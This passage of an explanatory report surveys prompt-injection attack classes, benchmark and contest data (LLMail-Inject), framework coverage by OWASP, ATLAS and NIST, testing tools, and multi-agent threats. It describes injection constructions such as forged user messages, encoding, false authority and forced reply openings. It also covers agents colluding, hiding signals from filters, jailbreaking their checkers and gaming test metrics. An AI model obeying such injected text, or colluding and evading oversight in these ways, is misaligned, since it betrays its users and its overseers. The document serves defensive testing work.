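| Direct instruction (Instruction Manipulation) | Is this an instruction, and does it outrank the others? | The email tells the assistant to drop its earlier orders and send the notes | Training the model to rank instructions by source |
| Counterfeit source (Structural Spoofing) | Where did this text come from? | Part of the email imitates the format of a message from the user or a tool's result | Marking outside text so that the model can tell it apart |
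| Obfuscation (same name) | What does the text say? | The email gives the instruction in code or in another language | Decoding text before checking it |
| Social pressure (Social Engineering) | Is there a good reason to comply? | The sender claims to be a manager with a deadline | Verifying authority outside the conversation |
| Invented scenario (Scenario Framing) | What situation is this? | The email declares that the assistant is in a test where nothing has consequences | Training the model to behave the same way in any scenario |
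| Forced form of answer (Output Coercion) | What form should the response take? | The email dictates the reply's opening words or forbids a refusal | Checking the output |

Each class works because of something the model learned in training. Chat models learn that certain markers introduce a message from the user or the developer, so they can treat other text in the same format as if that person had written it. Obfuscation works because a model can often read an encoded or translated instruction that a filter trained on plain English misses. Forcing the form of the answer works because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue.

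Written rules settle which category a borderline case belongs to. A claim to be the manager counts as social pressure when it appears in ordinary prose, but as a counterfeit source when it appears in a fake system message. Invisible characters count as obfuscation because they change the text the model receives, while white text on a white background counts as delivery because it hides the instruction only from people.

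An attack can belong to several classes. Almost every injection includes a direct instruction, so that class reveals little about an attack unless it is the attack's only class. The classes divide into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques.

In this classification, poisoned tool descriptions, poisoned memories and injections passed between agents are new delivery channels rather than new constructions, because the text they carry can use any of the six.

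Damianakis and Psounis call the six classes a heuristic, and the decisions are a simplified description of a model's behaviour, not its architecture. They acknowledge that merging social pressure with invented scenarios would still make sense. They would add a class only for attacks that work through a new mechanism, appear in at least three independent sources and need a different kind of defence.

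They also tested whether the constructions can be recovered from the text without labels. They used a language model to turn 4,663 attack texts into points in space, instructed it to represent rhetorical strategy rather than topic, and grouped nearby points. The groups agreed with the PIAtlas labels at 0.51, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Grouping the texts by benchmark scored 0.40. This is modest evidence that the constructions can be recovered, because each benchmark's writing style still strongly affected the groups. Texts from different benchmarks almost never fell into the same group, even when they used identical techniques (0.2% of such pairs, against 4.8% of random pairs).

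### What the standards name

Damianakis and Psounis compared their classes with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and sets of labels. They matched 779 categories (52%) to at least one class. The other 709 describe something else, such as the attacker's goal, the delivery channel or the kind of access the attacker needs.

No category required a seventh class, but this is weaker evidence than it seems from the large number of categories. The same two researchers defined the classes and judged the matches, and they could place an awkward category outside the taxonomy instead of adding a class for it.

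The crosswalk is more useful for finding what individual frameworks leave out. Counterfeit source is the class that appears least often in earlier schemes. It is a category in only 8 of the 29 schemes in Damianakis and Psounis's main comparison. Those eight include ATLAS, but not NIST's 2025 taxonomy or OWASP's 2026 entry for prompt injection.

| Class | OWASP's prompt injection entry (2026) | MITRE ATLAS (August 2026) | NIST taxonomy (2025) |
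| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct instruction | An example of overriding instructions | A technique for delayed instructions; overriding as a jailbreak strategy | One form of "injection hiding" |
| Counterfeit source | A remark in the advice on mitigation | False RAG Entry Injection | None |
| Obfuscation | Encoding, one of the entry's three main dimensions | LLM Prompt Obfuscation | Several categories, such as special encoding |
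| Social pressure | None | Jailbreak strategies, such as gradual escalation | The Crescendo attack, which escalates over a conversation |
| Invented scenario | None | Jailbreak strategies, such as role play | Role play |
| Forced form of answer | None | Jailbreak strategies, such as restricted output formats | Prefix injection, refusal suppression and style injection |

ATLAS only partly covers injections that counterfeit their source. Its False RAG Entry Injection technique covers a forged document among the material an application retrieves for the model. A tester who followed it would plant a fake document but might not try a fake user message or tool result. OWASP's remark is even narrower and concerns attackers who imitate the labels a system uses to show where text came from.

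ATLAS also lists most of its examples of social pressure, invented scenarios and forced answers under jailbreaks. A team that tests jailbreaks and prompt injection separately could therefore try role play against the model's safety training but never test role play in an email that asks the assistant to forward a file.

The Palo Alto Networks audit has a similar gap. It has no separate column for a counterfeit source or a forced form of answer, so it could not show whether benchmarks test them. Its columns for instructional attacks, persuasion and obfuscation correspond to PIAtlas classes, with persuasion covering both social pressure and invented scenarios. The other three columns describe delivery or access to the model.

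### What the benchmarks test

To compare benchmarks, Damianakis and Psounis combined 20 public datasets into a collection of 444,498 distinct attack instructions. They labelled 8,663 of them, with 4,663 from 13 benchmarks and 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a public contest. The labelled texts are templates, with a placeholder in place of the attacker's request where that request could be separated out. A benchmark counts as covering a class if at least 5% of its templates use it.

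| Benchmark | Templates | Direct instruction | Counterfeit source | Obfuscation | Social pressure | Invented scenario | Forced answer | Classes covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent Security Bench | 2,000 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2 |
| InjecAgent | 105 | 100% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 2 |
| AgentDojo | 36 | 100% | 94% | 8% | 89% | 0% | 0% | 4 |
| AgentDyn | 11 | 100% | 82% | 9% | 64% | 0% | 0% | 4 |
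| CyberSecEval 2 and 3 | 154 | 92% | 13% | 18% | 27% | 26% | 14% | 6 |

The four agent benchmarks (all but CyberSecEval) contain no invented scenarios and almost no attempts to force the form of the answer. Even "four classes" overstates the coverage, because AgentDojo and AgentDyn count as covering obfuscation on the basis of only four templates between them, all of which write a tool's arguments as data. A defence could do well on both benchmarks without being tested on an encoded or translated instruction.

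A large number of test cases doesn't guarantee variety in how the injections are built. Agent Security Bench's 2,000 templates combine five wordings with 400 tool names. AgentDojo's 629 cases cover many situations but use only a few ways of building the injection.

These counts describe the attack texts that come with each benchmark, and testers can substitute their own. In preliminary experiments, Damianakis and Psounis used a language model to adapt AgentDojo's injections, with PIAtlas as a guide, and tested them on models including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They report that at least one attack succeeded on a high share of tasks, but they haven't yet published the figures.

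Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 assigned the labels and quoted the words behind each one. Damianakis then labelled 300 of the texts without seeing the model's answers. The two agreed on 97.7% of the yes-or-no decisions about classes, with a kappa of 0.95. But Damianakis was the only human annotator and had helped to design the classes. The agreement is therefore good evidence that the model applied the rules as their designer would, but it doesn't show that an outside expert would agree. Labels for individual techniques are less reliable, since the two chose exactly the same set for only 56% of texts.

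### Attackers who adapt: LLMail-Inject

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that tested what people write when they can study a defence and try again. The contest ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. Its 839 participants made 461,640 attempts, which contained 208,095 unique prompts.

Each participant wrote an email to a simulated assistant. A simulated user then asked the assistant to summarise recent messages or answer a question about them. A participant won if the assistant retrieved the email, the defences did not flag it, and the assistant sent a message with the right address and content. In the hardest scenario, the content included a confidential profit forecast from another email.

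The organisers used four defences, separately and all together:

- Spotlighting marks outside text and tells the model not to follow instructions in it.
- Prompt Shield, a Microsoft product, classifies text as an injection or not.
- An LLM judge is a second use of a language model, with a prompt asking it to flag injections.
- TaskTracker compares the model's internal activity before and after it reads outside text, to detect whether it has drifted from the user's task.

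Participants knew how the defences worked and learned which parts of each attempt had succeeded. They couldn't see the assistant's replies, its system prompt, or the exact name of the tool for sending email.

Less than 1% of the about 371,000 submissions in the first phase succeeded completely. Of the total, 180,000 reached the model undetected, 7,200 of those made it call the email tool, and 3,000 did so with the right address and content. The attacks that the defences caught triggered the tool more often than the undetected ones (19% compared with 4%), so attackers had to give up some influence over the model to avoid detection.

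The defences also varied in strength. When Abdelnabi and colleagues reran them on first-phase emails that had triggered the tool, the LLM judge caught 99.4% and the original text classifier caught 60.4%. Teams that beat the judge failed about 506 times on average before succeeding, compared with 89 times for the classifier. In the second phase, nobody beat the combined defences on GPT-4o-mini, the stronger of the assistant's two models.

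### Contest attacks and benchmark attacks

Damianakis and Psounis found that the contest emails used a very different mix of constructions from the benchmarks. The third column below is calculated from their published counts. It leaves out Agent Security Bench because that benchmark's five wordings make up 43% of the benchmark templates. The last column adjusts the contest figures using the human annotator's labels.

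| Class | All 13 benchmarks | Without Agent Security Bench | Contest | Contest, adjusted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct instruction | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Counterfeit source | 35% | 32% | 76% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 9% | 69% | 63% |
| Social pressure | 29% | 52% | 67% | 59% |
| Invented scenario | 14% | 24% | 4% | 5% |
| Forced form of answer | 8% | 15% | 12% | 13% |

The differences in counterfeit source and obfuscation remain large after both adjustments. The difference in social pressure falls from 38 percentage points to about 7, so it depends heavily on one repetitive benchmark.

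About three-quarters of the contest attacks combined three or more classes, compared with less than a quarter of the benchmark attacks. A tester who tries each construction separately would therefore miss the combinations that most contest attacks used.

These percentages are still a poor guide to what other attackers would do. The contest had one main task, sending an email, and attackers shaped their texts to its defences. For example, text classifiers give attackers a reason to obfuscate, and defences that rely on markers give them a reason to imitate those markers. The percentages also count texts rather than teams, so a few persistent teams could have a large influence. The 292 teams in the first phase averaged almost 1,300 submissions each.

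The choice of sample matters too. All 4,000 texts come from the first phase and were drawn from data that over-represents emails that triggered the tool. In the second phase, the organisers removed special markers from incoming emails, which probably made some counterfeit sources less useful.

A common way of building an attack isn't necessarily an effective one. In their jailbreak tests, Hong and colleagues found that leaving out a single method can reverse which of two attack categories appears more effective. They also found that a low success rate can mean the model failed to carry out a transformed request, not that it recognised the danger. A weak model may resist an encoded instruction only because it can't decode it, so a more capable replacement could be less safe.

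There is better evidence that benchmark scores can make a model look too safe. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed contest attacks on models that had not been in the contest:

| Model | Attack success on earlier benchmarks | Attack success on contest emails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta SecAlign 70B, trained to resist prompt injection | Under 5% | 32% |
| GPT-5, with high reasoning | At most 0.2% on agent benchmarks | 22.8% |

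The contest emails differ from the benchmarks in task and set-up as well as wording, so construction may not explain the whole gap. Both models are also old now. Abdelnabi and colleagues later had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on techniques from the contest, and did not refine the ones that failed. Ten of the 500 worked against GPT-5.2 and 90 against GPT-5.4-mini. Newer models may resist more of these attacks, but attackers can also adapt.

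### The case for organising by delivery

OWASP's entry describes an injection mainly by where it enters, how it spreads and how the attacker encodes it. Entry points include the user's own input, retrieved documents, tool outputs, connections to tools and stored memory. The entry omits most of the ways to build the injection text that PIAtlas covers, but it may still be the better choice for the application builders who use OWASP's list.

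Builders can't list every sentence an attacker might write, but they can limit which documents an assistant reads, what it stores and what it can do afterwards. These limits work however the attacker constructs the injection. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* quotes OWASP's project leads, who advise developers to assume that the model will be fooled and to design the system so that nothing important breaks.

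Invicti, which sells security testing tools, points out that delivery also affects how long an attack lasts. PIAtlas puts the same text in the same class whether the assistant reads it once in an email or every day from its stored memory.

Real incidents support OWASP's choice. Damianakis and Psounis classified 13 that security researchers disclosed between 2024 and 2026. All 13 used a direct instruction, and five used a counterfeit source in their main version. Social pressure, invented scenarios and forced answers appeared in two each, and obfuscation in one. In many of them, the clever part was the delivery:

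- **Perplexity's Comet browser:** the attacker used a plain instruction and hid it behind a spoiler tag on Reddit.
- **GitHub Copilot Chat (CamoLeak):** the instruction was in a comment that reviewers couldn't see, and private code leaked one character at a time through requests for images.
- **Slack AI:** the attacker posted a message in a public channel, where the assistant could retrieve it. The text imitated an error message, so the construction mattered as well, but the data left through an ordinary link.
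- **ChatGPT's Atlas browser:** visible text on a web page addressed the agent directly, with no disguise at all.

Obfuscation appears in 1 in 13 of the incidents but in more than 60% of the contest texts. One likely reason is that a researcher demonstrating a flaw can stop once a plain instruction works, while the contestants had to get around defences. The incidents are also few and mostly involve systems with tools. They are good evidence that delivery matters, but they don't show that obfuscation can be ignored in a well-defended system.

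How an injection is built matters most when a system relies on recognising malicious text. EchoLeak's email got past Microsoft's classifier partly because its instructions addressed the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. A test that only tried the same blunt command at different points of entry would not have found that weakness. Damianakis and Psounis recommend that benchmarks report which classes they contain, include several templates for each, and add attacks from people who adapt to a defence. They also suggest searching for attacks class by class, but haven't yet shown that this finds them faster.

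A tester can combine the two approaches without trying every possible pair. For the mail assistant, the tester could first send the same harmless request through each entry point, such as an email, an attachment, a calendar entry and a stored memory. The tester could then try all six constructions, followed by some combinations, at the entry point that the filters are supposed to protect. This second step is less urgent if the assistant has no filter and can't send or delete anything.

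## Which layers of a deployed system come with tests?

Attackers can target much more of a deployed AI system than the text its model reads. In the mail assistant's case, they could attack the store of old messages it searches, the servers it runs on or the memory chips that hold its model's weights. OWASP's AI Testing Guide has 32 tests, including 14 for the application and six for infrastructure, but no hardware layer. Open-source testing tools focus even more on prompts. Ordinary security testing covers much of what these leave out, but it can miss attacks that use a valid file, document or request.

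| Layer | Part of the mail assistant | Example of an attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Application | The interface, the developer's prompts and the assistant's permissions | Making the assistant write a reply that runs a script in the reader's browser |
| Model | The language model | Finding out whether a person's record was in the training data |
| Data | Training data and the stored messages | Planting a document that changes the assistant's answers |
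| Infrastructure | Servers, model files and access keys | Replacing the model file with one that contains malicious code |
| Hardware | Processors and memory chips | Flipping bits in memory to corrupt the model |

### Thirty-two tests in four layers

OWASP (2025) published version 1 of the guide in November 2025 as a standard for testing "trustworthiness", which covers security as well as problems such as bias and hallucination. The file listing in OWASP's *www project ai testing guide* names every test. The last two columns below roughly classify the tests by their names and aims.

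| Layer | All tests | Tests for attacks or leaks | The same tests, sorted by target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Application | 14 | 10 | 8 |
| Model | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Infrastructure | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Data | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Hardware | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 32 | 23 | 23 |

The third column leaves out nine tests on subjects such as bias, explainability and consent to data use. The last column moves four tests to the layer that the attacker is trying to steal or corrupt. For example, OWASP files model extraction under the application and the poisoning of fine-tuning data under infrastructure. After these changes, the application has eight tests and each of the next three layers has five. The application's large lead therefore depends partly on how OWASP sorted the tests, but the lack of hardware tests doesn't.

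The counts also don't show how thorough the tests are. *owasp-ai-testing*, mastepanoski's summary of the guide, describes six checks within the single test for supply chain tampering, including scanning model files and auditing software libraries. By contrast, the tests for input leakage (application) and runtime exfiltration (data) overlap heavily, since both look for one user's data in another user's session and for sensitive text in logs.

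The next table adapts one test from each layer to the mail assistant. The procedures follow mastepanoski's summary, which also recommends keeping the input, the response and any logs as evidence.

| Test | Procedure | Expected result | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe outputs (application) | Get the assistant to include a harmless script in a reply, then open the reply in the mail program | The script appears as text and doesn't run | The request, the reply and a screenshot |
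| Membership inference (model) | Query the model with training records and with similar records it never saw, then compare its confidence | The two groups look alike | Both sets of scores |
| Supply chain tampering (infrastructure) | Compare the model file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, with the publisher's, and scan the file for malicious code | The checksums match and the scan finds nothing | Both checksums and the scan report |
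| Runtime exfiltration (data) | Enter an invented customer number as one user, then look for it in another user's session and in the logs | The number doesn't reach the other user or appear unprotected in the logs | Both sessions and the log search |

An outsider with an ordinary account could run the first test, but the other three require training records, model files or logs. If a company gives a tester only a login, the tester cannot carry out much of the guide.

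Some results also need interpretation. Membership inference tests have no obvious cut-off, so the tester must decide in advance how large a difference in confidence counts as a failure. A matching checksum shows that nobody changed the model file after the publisher computed the checksum, but the model may already have contained a backdoor.

### What garak and PyRIT exercise

garak, from NVIDIA, and PyRIT, from Microsoft, are free tools that send attacks to a model and judge its responses automatically. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* rates them and eight other open-source tools against 15 threats.

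| Threat | Tools that address it (of 10) | garak and PyRIT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evasion (inputs altered to mislead a model) | 10 | Both |
| Direct prompt injection | 5 | Both |
| Model poisoning during development | 3 | Neither |
| Model theft through queries | 1 | Neither |
| Model inversion and membership inference | 1 | Neither |
| Indirect prompt injection | 1 | Neither |
| Denial of service; training data poisoning; model poisoning in operation; theft of training data; disclosure of data in outputs; leaks of users' inputs; model theft during development; model theft in operation; outputs that carry an attack | 0 | Neither |

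By these ratings, garak and PyRIT each address two of the 15 threats, and nine threats have no tool. In the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, the two tools test for prompt injection, but none of the ten tools addresses improper output handling or the denial-of-service part of unbounded consumption.

The ratings are dated and not very careful. The reviewers assessed the tools as of September 2024, using public information such as documentation. They credited garak and PyRIT with object detection, an image task, but listed text as the only data type either tool supports. OWASP's April 2026 crosswalk shows broader coverage, linking garak, PyRIT and a third tool to at least 11 of its 41 entries.

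Newer or more general tools also fill some of the nine gaps. Giskard maps its denial-of-service probe to unbounded consumption (LLM10 in the 2025 numbering). ZAP, a scanner for ordinary web applications, has an add-on with test inputs that check whether a model reveals memorised training data, such as credit card numbers. ZAP's *Fuzz AI Files* describes tests that look for canaries, distinctive sequences planted in the training data to make any leak easy to recognise.

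A tool with many attacks can still cover a narrow range. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024) compared four scanners by counting their attack-evaluation pairs, each of which combines an attack with a way to judge the response. garak had more than 20 pairs and Giskard had nine, but garak's pairs focused on jailbreaks.

The scanners also judged success differently, so their success rates are not directly comparable, even for the same model. garak matched strings of text, while PyRIT and Giskard used a language model as the judge. A tool that counts every response without a refusal phrase as a successful attack would include confused answers that a language model might recognise as harmless. But a language model can also misjudge responses, and PyRIT includes a way to evaluate its judge. garak's reports contain every prompt, response and verdict, so a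 person can recheck the verdicts.

Adding more prompts would not close most of the remaining gaps, because a scanner that only sends messages and reads replies can't check who can download the model file or whether the server is running outdated software.

### Testing the retrieval store

A prompt-only test can miss failures in the retrieval store, the collection of documents that an assistant searches before it answers. Suppose the mail assistant serves a whole company, and an employee asks about a colleague's salary. If the assistant refuses, a scanner records a pass, but the search may already have fetched the confidential salary letter and given it to the model.

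OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing the document store without the model. The tester searches it using different users' logins and checks whether each user gets only the documents they are allowed to see. If the store returns a salary letter to the wrong employee, the test fails, even if the model would not repeat its contents.

Other tests follow a document through the system:

- **Adding a document:** the tester uploads a file with a harmless planted instruction by the normal route and confirms that a realistic question retrieves it. Only then does the tester check whether the model obeys. If the model does nothing, the tester knows that the file did reach it.
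- **Forging its origin:** the tester changes the author or date and checks whether the system trusts the document more.
- **Deleting it:** the tester removes the original and checks that it has also gone from the search index and any temporary copies.
- **Stealing the index:** the tester takes the numerical representations that the store uses for searching and tries to reconstruct the text from them. This imitates an attacker with a stolen backup.

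The AI Testing Guide also has a test for the retrieval store, called embedding manipulation. According to mastepanoski's summary, the test includes planting content and checking access controls. The gap in coverage of the store is therefore more in the tools than in the written procedures. OWASP AI Exchange asks testers to report as a finding any route into the store that they didn't test, so that readers don't assume it is safe.

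### Can ordinary security testing fill the gaps?

The limited coverage of the lower layers is partly deliberate. OWASP AI Exchange leaves conventional penetration testing out of its testing chapter because many other resources cover it. The table of contents in a copy of the AI Exchange hosted by the IT certification body EXIN lists direct leaks and manipulation of retrieval data under "conventional" threats. An AI guide that repeated every server and database test would be very long and probably worse than the specialist guides.

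Existing standards can cover some AI assets without much change. OWASP AI Exchange's *Development-time threats* advises organisations to protect training data and model parameters by adding them to the security management system they already have. It describes one of its controls as fully covered by the monitoring section of ISO/IEC 27002, a catalogue of general security controls.

Resource exhaustion can also be an ordinary software flaw. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* records one in AnythingLLM, an application for chatting with documents. Versions before 1.0.0 could consume uncontrolled amounts of resources through the function that accepts links. A web tester could look for this flaw without knowing anything about language models. For testing resilience more generally, RAND's *Misuse-Resilience Testing* lists established products such as JMeter, which simulates heavy traffic, and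 Chaos Monkey, which shuts down servers to see whether a service keeps running.

These tests work less well when an attack breaks no technical rule:

| Risk | What ordinary testing can find | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supply chain compromise | Altered files and libraries with known flaws | A backdoor that was in the model when its publisher released it |
| Weaknesses in the retrieval store | Wrong permissions and flaws in the software that reads documents | A document from an authorised user that distorts the assistant's answers |
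| Weaknesses in serving infrastructure | Exposed keys, outdated software and public storage | Little that is specific to AI, if the tester knows which systems to include |
| Resource exhaustion | Too many requests and oversized uploads | One short, valid request that makes the model reason for a long time |

The mail assistant might cope well with a traffic test of 10,000 simple questions, but that test would not reveal a weakness to OverThink's decoy puzzles. The AI Testing Guide's resource exhaustion test is better suited to this because, according to mastepanoski, it uses complex prompts as well as bursts of traffic, and checks how the prompts affect cost. OWASP therefore has a procedure for this attack, although the benchmarks that the Palo Alto Networks auditors examined don't measure it.

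*Development-time threats* also makes an exception for the supply chain. Data and models come from suppliers that a normal software inventory may not include. Developers also run supplied components while they are still building the system, so an organisation that scans only its finished product could be compromised during development.

Even when the right tests exist, a company may not run them. It might hire one team to attack its chatbot and another to test its website, with neither checking the server that stores the model files. Automated tools may not catch the omission. Soumya Srivastava writes in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)* that finding infrastructure misconfigurations and poisoned retrieval data generally takes manual work. The article is on the blog of SecureLayer7, which sells such work, but the claim is consistent with what prompt-based scanners can observe.

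Two newer documents could help connect AI systems to general security work. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, gives guidelines for managing the cybersecurity risks of AI systems but leaves the choice of tests to the organisation. OWASP's *AISVS* is more concrete. It is a standard for verifying AI security, from data collection to a system's retirement, and every requirement in it is meant to be testable. A tester could use it to scope an infrastructure test and then carry out the work with ordinary tools.

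Methods for testing serving infrastructure already exist, so the gap there is mostly one of scope. An organisation that relies on ordinary testing alone does have gaps for poisoned data and costly requests, but OWASP's guides supply procedures for both.

The AI Testing Guide has no test for bit flips in memory, and ATLAS doesn't list Rowhammer, an attack that causes them. A company that rents a model over the internet couldn't run such a test because its provider owns the chips, but it could ask how the provider protects customers who share a machine. The missing test matters more to organisations that host valuable models on their own or shared servers, because an attacker who can run a program on the same machine may be able to flip bits in the model's memory.

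### RAID-AI and ransomware

In October 2026, two leaders of an OWASP project on listing the components of AI systems released a framework for ransomware, another infrastructure problem. Ransomware attackers typically encrypt or steal an organisation's files and demand payment. Behnaz Karimi developed the Ransomware Assessment and Incident Defense Framework for AI Systems (RAID-AI) over two years with help from Yuvaraj Govindarajulu, Poireault (2026) reports in *New Framework Puts Ransomware Resilience for AI Systems in Focus*.

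RAID-AI is a free online questionnaire in which security staff rate the maturity of their organisation's controls from 0 to 5. Some controls are general, such as recovery and staff training, and others concern AI data, tools and running systems. The results appear as dashboards and a report on weaknesses. RAID-AI also maps its controls to two voluntary US security frameworks, and users can map attacks to ATT&CK, ATLAS and NIST's adversarial taxonomy.

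The evidence that ransomware groups already target AI systems is thin. Karimi told Poireault that such attacks are slowly starting to happen and cited two examples: a 2025 report about ransomware groups using data poisoning, and an alleged attack on the drug company Novo Nordisk in June 2026, in which hackers claimed to have stolen AI models. Stealing a model can support extortion, but it doesn't lock an organisation out of its systems.

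AI recovery is still worth treating separately, because a general recovery exercise could appear to succeed even when the restored data is poisoned. Suppose attackers poison a hospital's training data in March and encrypt its servers in April. If the hospital restores a backup from the week before the encryption, every file will open correctly, but the data and any model trained on it since March will still be poisoned.

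RAID-AI can prompt a team to discuss that problem, but it doesn't test for it. It doesn't connect to the organisation's systems or verify the answers, so a team could give itself a 5 for recovery without having restored a model. Karimi suggests that managers, engineers and AI security specialists agree on the ratings together, which should catch some overly optimistic scores. Karimi hopes to add practical instructions for individual controls and to build a similar tool for agents.

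An organisation could combine the questionnaire with a recovery exercise. It would restore the model, compare its checksum with a trusted record, and run a fixed set of inputs to see whether the outputs still meet the standard it set before the attack. OWASP AI Exchange recommends this kind of output test for detecting poisoning. The test should reveal broad damage, but it could miss a backdoor.

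## How well do the frameworks cover agents and multi-agent systems?

The best frameworks offer some guidance on most threats to agents, but specific defences against only a small share of them. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems (groups of agents that exchange messages, data or authority). OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative came first, with at least indirect guidance on 65.3% of the threats and a specific defence against 14.5%.

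The guides leave out some threats even though researchers have already demonstrated the attacks. Hardly anyone has tested the other missing threats, so there is little evidence about them.

### Where the 193 threats came from

Nguyen and colleagues work with Crew Scaler, a small research organisation, and wrote the paper in response to a request for information from NIST. They began with an 86-chapter technical description of multi-agent systems. They then had a generative AI model look for threats to each component and explain how each threat differed from known threats to a single model. This produced about 1,700 candidates, which one expert, certified by NVIDIA in agentic AI, reviewed for accuracy and scope. The final list groups 193 threats into nine categories.

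The model's explanations are a weak filter, because a model that must give a reason will nearly always produce one. For example, one listed threat is that a malicious browser extension captures a user's keystrokes and approves an action the user never meant to allow, but this works just as well against a single agent's approval screen. One of the source material's ten parts is about an NVIDIA framework, so some threats on the list concern particular NVIDIA products that few general guides would mention.

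Nguyen and colleagues present the threats as plausible, not as confirmed flaws in any product. They have not finished searching the literature for evidence on each one.

### What 65.3% means

Each framework received a score from 1 to 3 for every threat, for a total of 3,088 scores. A 1 means minimal guidance, a 2 means moderate or indirect coverage, and a 3 means a direct and specific mitigation. The paper doesn't report who assigned the scores or whether a second rater agreed with them.

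The table shows six of the frameworks. Several figures in the last column are calculated from the published counts.

| Framework | Threats scoring 2 or 3 | Threats scoring 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OWASP Agentic Security Initiative | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| US Defense Department's generative AI toolkit | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, by two Amazon researchers | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |
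| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and attack taxonomy, scored together | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| US Government Accountability Office's framework | 40.9% | 0% |

At a threshold of 1, every framework would cover 100% of the threats, because the scale starts at 1. At a threshold of 2, the accountability framework covers 40% of them through provisions such as human supervision and traceable records. At a threshold of 3, it covers none, and ATLAS moves from fourth place to second.

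OWASP's 65.3% consists of 28 threats with a score of 3 and 98 with a score of 2. Only a score of 3 means that OWASP provides a mitigation, so most of the threats counted in the 65.3% don't have one. A score of 3 also doesn't mean that OWASP provides a test for the threat.

The score was also given to a suite of five OWASP documents, so it doesn't apply to a company that uses only the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. ATLAS's score is out of date because it is based on the spring 2025 release, which came out before MITRE added techniques for attacking agents' memories and tools.

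The paper's abstract states that no framework covers a majority of any single category, which contradicts these results. At a threshold of 2, one framework covers 65.3% of all the threats, so it must cover more than half of at least one category.

### The weakest categories

| Category | Threats | Average of 16 frameworks | Best framework's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-determinism (the same input can lead to different actions) | 34 | 1.231 | 1.68 (Defense Department toolkit) |
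| Data leakage | 34 | 1.340 | 1.71 (Defense Department toolkit) |
| Trust exploitation (for example, one agent acts on a false message from another) | 34 | 1.369 | 2.09 (ATLAS) |

These three categories contain 102 of the 193 threats, so they lower every framework's total. Injection has only seven, so even good coverage of it adds little.

Non-determinism is also an odd category for a list of threats. A framework could deal with it by requiring repeated tests, rather than adding a separate entry for each unpredictable component.

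Five threats scored 1 in all 16 frameworks. Three involve specialised planning methods that many agents don't use, and one involves exploiting an agent's resource limits. The fifth is "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", a leftover category that no framework could address specifically. These gaps are therefore less alarming than they sound.

### Threats that need more than one agent

An attack on a multi-agent system doesn't necessarily depend on having several agents. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Agents Fail Together*, a survey of 197 works, separate four cases. Suppose that a hidden instruction in an email leads a mail assistant to ask a payments agent to pay a false invoice:

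- **Inherited:** the mail assistant could pay invoices itself and would have paid this one just as readily without the second agent.
- **Amplified:** the assistant would sometimes have paid by itself, but the attack succeeds more often or costs more with the second agent.
- **Composition-induced:** the assistant can't make payments and the payments agent never reads outside email, so the attack works only when the two are connected.
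- **Structurally multi-agent:** the failure is a relationship between agents, such as two agents that secretly agree to approve each other's payments.

A tester can distinguish the first three by repeating the attack without the connection between the agents. That doesn't work for collusion, because a single agent can't collude. The tester has to keep the group and change something about it, such as which agents can exchange messages.

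OWASP has a separate guide to modelling threats in multi-agent systems. In August 2025, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt proposed 17 additions to it in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*. They judged that the guide didn't cover ten of these and partially covered the other seven. The table lists seven of the 17. The last column is an inference from OWASP's descriptions of its entries.

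| Proposed threat | Example | Closest entry in OWASP's agentic Top 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heterogeneous multi-agent exploits | An attacker splits a harmful task between a well-guarded model and a jailbroken one | None |
| Emergent covert coordination | Two agents develop a shared signal that gets past a content filter | None |
| Delegation pressure exploits | A planning agent forces a task through although a checking agent objects | None |
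| Context distortion from security monitoring | A filter rewrites a database request and drops a detail, so the database returns sensitive data | None |
| Unsafe delegation escalation | A checking agent inherits permission to carry out tasks | Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) |
| Hallucinated inference | One agent invents a software function and another accepts it on trust | Cascading failures (ASI08) |
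| Emergent insider threats | An agent with a conflicting goal jailbreaks the agent that checks its work | Rogue agents (ASI10) |

OWASP does not appear to have said which of the proposals it adopted, if any. None of the 17 names is an entry title in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP published later in 2025. Unsafe delegation is the most likely to have been adopted, because Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt had marked it as not covered and ASI03 now includes the abuse of privileges that agents pass to one another. The older guide already partly covered hallucinated inference and insider threats, so their overlap with the Top 10 is weak evidence that OWASP used the proposal.

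Some of the proposed failures can occur with a single agent and no attacker. For example, an agent can learn to satisfy a test's scoring rule without doing the task ("metric overfitting" in the proposal). OWASP could reasonably leave such failures to reliability guides. Leaving out the split task is harder to justify, because an attacker chooses it deliberately and it can pass each model's own safety checks.

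Some evidence suggests that agents trust each other too much. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study, *The Dark Side of LLMs*, in which direct prompt injection had a success rate of 41.2%, compared with 82.4% for requests from another agent. Some models refused a malicious command from a person but carried out the same command when it came from another agent. A team that tests each agent only with messages from users would miss this weakness.

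### The Model Context Protocol

Agents also depend on tools that other people run. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect language models to tools and data, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, describe how a connection works:

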